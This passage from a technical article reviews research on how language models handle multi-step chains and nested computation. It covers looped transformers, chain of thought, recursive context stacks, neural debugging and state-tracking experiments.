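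Size matters more once a model has been edited. Before editing, eleven models had a reach between 1.4 and 3.6. The best edits raised it to 6 in Llama-3.2-1B, 13 in Qwen3-0.6B and 22 in Qwen3-1.7B. The other eight models, all with 3 billion parameters or more, reached at least 24, the longest length in that test. The number of layers may explain part of the difference among the smallest models, since Llama-3.2-1B has only 16 and the two Qwen models have 28.

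### Two links after a trillion tokens

Allen-Zhu found an even shorter limit in *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2*, whose full results were public by December 2025. He trained models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of filtered web text, then tested them on seven short sentences. Three sentences give people's birth years, three say that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three people, and the last asks for the birth year of one of the second three. The test therefore contains three chains of length 2, and guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time.

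The 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50%. All the other models, including several designs that replace attention with a running memory, scored within five percentage points of guessing. When Allen-Zhu placed 500 tokens of unrelated text between the sentences, the larger transformers' advantage mostly disappeared. Without that text, every model could retrieve a birth year stated directly, so the difficulty was following the link.

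These transformers did much worse than models of similar size in the survey of assignment programs, where Llama-3.1-8B scored 81% at length 2 and Qwen3-8B scored 98%. The gap could be due to training, since Llama-3.1-8B trained on about 15 times as many tokens, or to differences between the tests. Assignments use single letters and resemble code, while the birth-year test uses full names and requires the model to write out the right year. The OLMo checkpoints are further evidence that two links are hard to learn from ordinary pretraining, since the unmodified model's reach was still below 2 after 336 billion tokens.

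Allen-Zhu recommends including examples of such reasoning early in pretraining because he thinks it is hard to add later. He cites earlier experiments in which LoRA failed to teach a model to correct mistakes in mathematics, and argues that a wholly new skill requires larger changes to the weights. If he is right, the success of a 65,537-parameter edit means that following long chains is not a wholly new skill for Qwen3-8B. But LoRA's failure on one skill doesn't show that it would fail on every new one. The weights of his transformers are public, so researchers could train the rank-8 edit on them and see whether a model that barely follows two links can learn to follow ten.

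### Training with repeated layers

*From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary transformers with looped ones and with "grown" ones, which begin training with few layers and gain more by copying layers from the middle. The copied layers start out identical but can then change separately. One test uses assignment chains of lengths 1 to 3 with five possible answers, so random guessing is right 20% of the time.

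On the code version of this test, most models scored close to chance at lengths 2 and 3. Kapl and colleagues then fine-tuned them on examples of both lengths. A grown model and a looped one were above chance with 64 examples, while the ordinary model was still near chance with 128. With more examples, all the grown and looped models did better than the ordinary one. When the researchers let the repeated layers of looped models change separately during fine-tuning, the models did worse, despite having more trainable parameters. Sharing weights between steps therefore seems to help a model learn this task, as one would expect if each step needs the same operation. But chains of length 3 are too short to show whether the models learned a procedure that also works on longer chains.

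Repeating a middle block without further training improved the grown models, in the best case doubling accuracy on a task that requires copying words. The gains on assignment chains were smaller. After the models were trained with one extra repetition late in pretraining, up to three repetitions helped the grown model on a basic assignment task. More repetitions did not improve the looped model, which already repeated its middle block four times.

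In *Learning from Recurrence*, Chen, Elsdon and Goksen (2026) examined how extra loops change a language model's ordinary predictions. They converted OLMo-2-1B into a looped model by repeating four middle layers, then continued its training. Across four passes, the highest-ranked token stayed the same at 95.6% of positions. When it changed, the new top token had almost always been among the top five after the first pass. The loops seem mostly to shift probability among tokens that were already likely, which would fit Ouro's failure to follow longer chains by default.

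The loops may still do a lot of useful computation despite the small number of changes. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, four passes raised the model's accuracy from 40.9% to 56.2%. Most tokens in a written solution are easy to predict, and changing a single number can decide whether the answer is right. Chen and colleagues' measurements don't show whether the model found the right number by following several steps inside its loops or by choosing better between two candidates it already had.

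## What changes when a model writes out its intermediate steps?

The number of layers limits what a transformer can compute in a single forward pass. A language model runs one pass for each token it generates, and each new token becomes input to the next pass. Writing out intermediate steps before the answer, known as chain of thought, therefore gives the model more passes and lets it store intermediate results in the text.

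To evaluate `(2+(3*(4-1)))`, a model can copy out the expression repeatedly, each time replacing the innermost bracket with its value:

`(2+(3*(4-1)))`
`(2+(3*3))`
`(2+9)`
`11`

Each line requires the same operation. The model can find an innermost pair of brackets without tracking nesting depth by looking for the first closing bracket and the nearest opening bracket before it. The unfinished work, "2 plus" and "3 times", stays in the text until it is needed.

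Written tokens also make results available to every layer. Within one pass, a value computed in layer 30 can only reach later layers, which is why some models in *Hopping Too Late* identified a person too late to look up the next fact. Once the model writes the value down, later passes can use it from the first layer onward. But a choice among 150,000 tokens conveys at most about 17 bits, so longer results take several tokens.

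*Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier proofs that a transformer of fixed size can carry out any computation if it can write enough intermediate steps. These proofs don't establish whether training produces a model that does so reliably.

### Locating and replacing

Zhiyuan He (2026), in *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks*, first tested small GPT-2 models that had to give the value of a Boolean expression directly. The expressions put each operator after its inputs, so `10+` means "1 or 0", `*` means "and", and `-` means "not". This notation needs no brackets, so nesting depth here means the number of levels of operations. The training expressions had at most five operations. Accuracy on longer and deeper ones was as follows:

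| Nesting depth | 5 operations | 6 operations | 8 operations | 10 operations | 12 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 86% | 66% | 80% | 74% |
| 5 | 98% | 82% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| 6 | – | 64% | 53% | 54% | 53% |
| 7 | – | – | 53% | 51% | 53% |

The paper concludes that depth matters far more than length, because accuracy has an average correlation of −0.92 with depth and only −0.21 with length. But at depth 4, which the models had seen in training, increasing the number of operations from five to eight cut accuracy from 100% to 66%, where guessing would score about 50%. Accuracy then levelled off, which makes the correlation with length look weak.

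The paper also argues that each layer can resolve only one level of nesting, but the shallow training data seems more likely to be the main limit. If the number of layers were the main limit, a model with eight layers should handle deeper expressions than one with four, but the two differed by less than one percentage point at every depth up to 10.

The paper's alternative, called looped locate-and-replace, solves the innermost operations in rounds. In each round, one network, the locator, marks where those operations end. A program cuts the expression at the marks, and a second network, the replacer, rewrites each piece with its operation replaced by the result. The program joins the pieces and starts the next round. For example:

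`10+0-*1*` → `11*1*` → `11*` → `1`

The first round cuts the expression into `10+`, `0-` and `*1*`, solves the first two pieces and copies the third. Each round removes all the innermost operations at once, so the number of rounds equals the nesting depth.

After training on expressions up to depth 5, this procedure scored 66.7% on Boolean expressions at depth 12, compared with 51.8% for a model that answered directly. If it guessed at random whenever it failed, it solved about a third of the expressions and got the rest of its correct answers by chance. The comparison somewhat favours the procedure, because its networks learned from individual reductions while the direct model learned only from final answers.

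Errors add up over the rounds. In a test on inputs of length 20, the position encoding chosen for the locator gave 96% accuracy. If errors were independent, a step that reliable would succeed twelve times in a row only 61% of the time.

In an ablation, Zhiyuan He kept the rounds but removed the locating and replacing, and accuracy fell to zero by depth 8. Repetition alone is not enough if the model can't perform each step accurately. Repeating layers inside the network can work better. A looped transformer in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) was trained on Boolean expressions nested up to 8 levels and stayed above 90% accuracy at 14 levels without writing any steps.

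### A stack of contexts

In ordinary chain of thought, all the working stays in one growing text. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, define a recursive model that gives each subproblem a text of its own, called a context. When the model writes a call, the current context pauses and a new one opens that contains only the subproblem. When the model writes a return, that context closes and only its answer goes back to the one that made the call. In simplified form, the earlier expression runs like this:

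| Step | Waiting contexts | Active context | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | `2+(3*(4-1))` | call `3*(4-1)` |
| 2 | `2+` | `3*(4-1)` | call `4-1` |
| 3 | `2+`, then `3*` | `4-1` | return 3 |
| 4 | `2+` | `3*3` | return 9 |
| 5 | none | `2+9` | return 11 |

This is a true stack, implemented entirely by the surrounding program. The program stores the waiting contexts, hides them from the model, reopens the most recent one at each return and inserts the answer. The model starts each call, writes the subproblem and works out the answer. It never has to keep track of how many calls are open or which one to resume next. The system as a whole therefore passes the tests of reuse and resumption by design, regardless of what happens inside a forward pass.

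Yang, Srebro and Li prove that a recursive model whose active context can hold on the order of S tokens can solve any problem that takes time exponential in S, provided S is at least the length of the input. With the same context, ordinary chain of thought is limited to problems that take roughly S² steps. The S-token limit doesn't include the contexts of calls waiting for nested calls to finish, and there may be exponentially many of these. The recursive model loses its advantage over a model that periodically summarises its own working if the number of nested calls has a fixed limit.

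They also trained models with 3.18 million parameters to evaluate positions in Go on a 4 × 4 board by reproducing the search of an exact solver. A search counted as correct only if it matched the solver's. On searches longer than those in training, the recursive model got 38.5% right, compared with 1.0% for ordinary chain of thought.

Checking only the final answers would have hidden much of this kind of difference. On new positions like those in training, all three methods tested named the right winner at least 96.5% of the time. When the written search also had to be a valid proof, chain of thought fell to 81.6%, while the recursive model scored 96.9%.

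### Why hiding the rest of the text helps

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, asked whether separate contexts change what a model learns. They trained two six-layer transformers on the same evaluations of nested expressions such as `add(square(double(2)),1)`, with arithmetic modulo 10. One saw the complete record of calls and returns, and the other saw only the active context. Training records had at most 595 tokens. Accuracy on new expressions depended on the length of the full record:

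| Length relative to the training limit | Active context only | Complete record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| over 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

With ten possible answers, guessing would score about 10%. The model given only the active context also stayed accurate as calls nested more deeply than in training, while the other model steadily got worse. A long evaluation consists mostly of short contexts like those in training, so the first model rarely receives unfamiliar input. Its accuracy drops on the longest records, where some of the contexts are longer too.

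The second model could in principle have performed equally well. Yang, Li and colleagues prove that a transformer reading the complete record can simulate the recursive model with a constant number of extra layers. It has to identify which calls are still open, which is the same problem as finding the unclosed brackets in a Dyck string, but a trained model may learn an easier rule instead.

Writing out intermediate steps doesn't prevent a model from learning shortcuts, because it can learn one from the steps themselves. One experiment used training sets in which a misleading clue always agreed with the answer. In one set, the clue was the result of an inner call, which always equaled the final answer. On a test set where the two differed, the model that saw the full context scored 7.0% and gave the inner result 92.7% of the time. The model that saw only the active context, which left out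 the clue, scored 87.3%.

### Running programs one step at a time

Xu and colleagues used a method that falls between keeping one growing text and using separate contexts. They trained a 10-layer transformer with 59.5 million parameters to run programs in MicroPy, a small language that can express any computation. The model writes one step at a time, in which it looks up a definition or value, or simplifies an expression. When a call finishes, the surrounding program deletes the call's intermediate steps and keeps only the result. The end of the text then acts as the top of a stack, and the unfinished outer calls remain visible before it.

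The model was trained on randomly generated programs with records of at most 128 lines. It then predicted every token correctly on programs written by people, including binary multiplication and a solver for logic puzzles, with records of up to 7,552 lines. The researchers made sure training covered every kind of step, including steps with rare arrangements of unfinished calls, so the long programs mostly recombined familiar steps. The text still had to fit in the model's window of 4,096 tokens.

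The systems divide the work differently:

| System | Where unfinished work is kept | What the surrounding program does | What the model must find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | One growing text | Feeds each token back | The relevant step in everything written so far |
| Locate-and-replace | The shrinking expression | Cuts, joins and repeats | The innermost operations |
| MicroPy with deletion | One text | Deletes finished calls | The current call and the definitions it needs |
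| Recursive model | Separate contexts | Stores, hides and restores them | The next step in the active context |

### Models that predict program execution

Programmers can record a Python program as it runs, listing each executed line and the values of its variables. *Code World Model*, a language model with 32 billion parameters, was trained on such records of more than 120 million functions. In *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026) trained it further to respond to debugger commands. Given some code and the current values of its variables, the model predicts, without running the code, the state that would result from stepping into a function call, stepping over it, jumping to the end of the current function or jumping to a chosen line.

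The training data came from trees in which each function call is a branch below the line that made it, so a state's depth in the tree equals the number of unfinished calls. Stepping into a call moves down the tree one line at a time. To step over a call, the model must predict the effect of the whole call without writing out the steps inside it.

No outside program keeps a stack here, so when a call returns, the model must recover the calling function's variables from earlier in the text to list them all in the record. This tests resumption more demandingly than the task a recursive model faces. The 32-billion-parameter model predicted the next state correctly more than 90% of the time for each of the main commands, and most errors were in values rather than in which line came next. These results don't separate shallow calls from deep ones, so they can't show how deeply calls can be nested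 with the model still resuming correctly.

Beck and colleagues also measured how much the written states help by varying how many they showed the model before it jumped to the result of a short Python function. Accuracy fell as the jump skipped more states, and more steeply for a smaller model with 1.8 billion parameters. The larger model still got 83.2% of outputs right when it jumped straight to the line that returns the result, so it doesn't need a complete record for many of these functions.

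### Learning from printed values

Ordinary code rarely comes with a full record of its variables, but it often contains print statements. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, tested whether models can learn to track values from these alone. A simplified version of their programs is:

`a, b, c = 1, 2, 3`
`a, b = b, a`
`b, c = c, b`
`print(c)`

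The first swap makes b equal to 1, and the second moves that 1 to c, so the program prints 1. Nothing here is nested, but the harder programs rearrange five variables in any order. A transformer with a fixed number of layers is thought to be unable to do this for sequences of every length.

When Qwen3-0.6B was fine-tuned on programs with 64 commands, its accuracy dropped quickly as the programs printed values less often. When each command could rearrange all five variables instead of swapping two, the model didn't learn the task if there were any gaps between prints. Each print shows only part of the state, so the model must combine it with earlier prints, but frequent prints leave fewer changes to work out at once.

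A linear recurrent network, which updates a running state at each token, did much better. After training on programs of up to 64 commands, with at most eight between prints, it remained accurate on longer programs with fewer prints. A transformer of the same size, trained from scratch on the same programs, failed to learn the task because it had to predict values across gaps in the text it was given. The experiment didn't let it write the missing values itself.

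### Tests with and without written reasoning

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) tested Qwen-32B on programming problems with and without written reasoning. On problems with code nested four to six levels deep, the model scored 86.2% with reasoning and 0.0% without it. But even at one level, it scored 95.2% with reasoning and only 28.6% without it, so nesting explains only part of the gap.

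Plain chains show a similar contrast. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested models on chains of statements that each equate one item with another. A model without extended reasoning was wrong about 58% of the time on chains of two links and 85% on chains of three. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning before answering, was wrong 0.04% of the time at three links and 0.78% at seven. Its error rate roughly doubled with each extra link, so even a small error per step could matter on much longer chains.

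Other models have handled far longer chains. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most of sixteen open-weight models could follow chains of 128 simple deductions, though DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored only 70%. These chains had no distractions, and models that gave short direct answers usually succeeded too. Some models may have found the end of the chain without following every link, a shortcut that programs with several competing chains prevent.

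Nesting seems to cause errors sooner. All seven models in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) correctly evaluated algebraic expressions nested up to four levels deep. At eight levels, Qwen3-235B got 17% right and the other six models got none. *Beyond Accuracy* attributes this to a limit on working memory, arguing that an expression with d levels requires 2^d partial results at once. But a procedure that finishes one branch before starting the next needs to keep only about one result per level. The number of operations may be a better explanation. If every operation has two inputs, a full expression has 15 operations at four levels and 255 at eight. With an error rate of 0.5% per operation, accuracy would fall from 93% to 28% even if the model always kept track of its position in the expression.

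More recent models also lose accuracy as problems nest more deeply. *CombEval* (2026) tested counting problems built from one to four nested operations. GPT-5.5 and versions of DeepSeek and Gemini that reason before answering lost less accuracy than weaker models did.

Changing the program around a model can improve its accuracy on nested tasks without changing the model. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, gave eight open-weight language models tasks with tool calls nested eight levels deep. Accuracy ranged from 1% to 15% when a model had to handle all the levels in one call, and from 43% to 99% when a program split the task so that each call handled one level. The models could often carry out a single level, and the program kept the levels in order.
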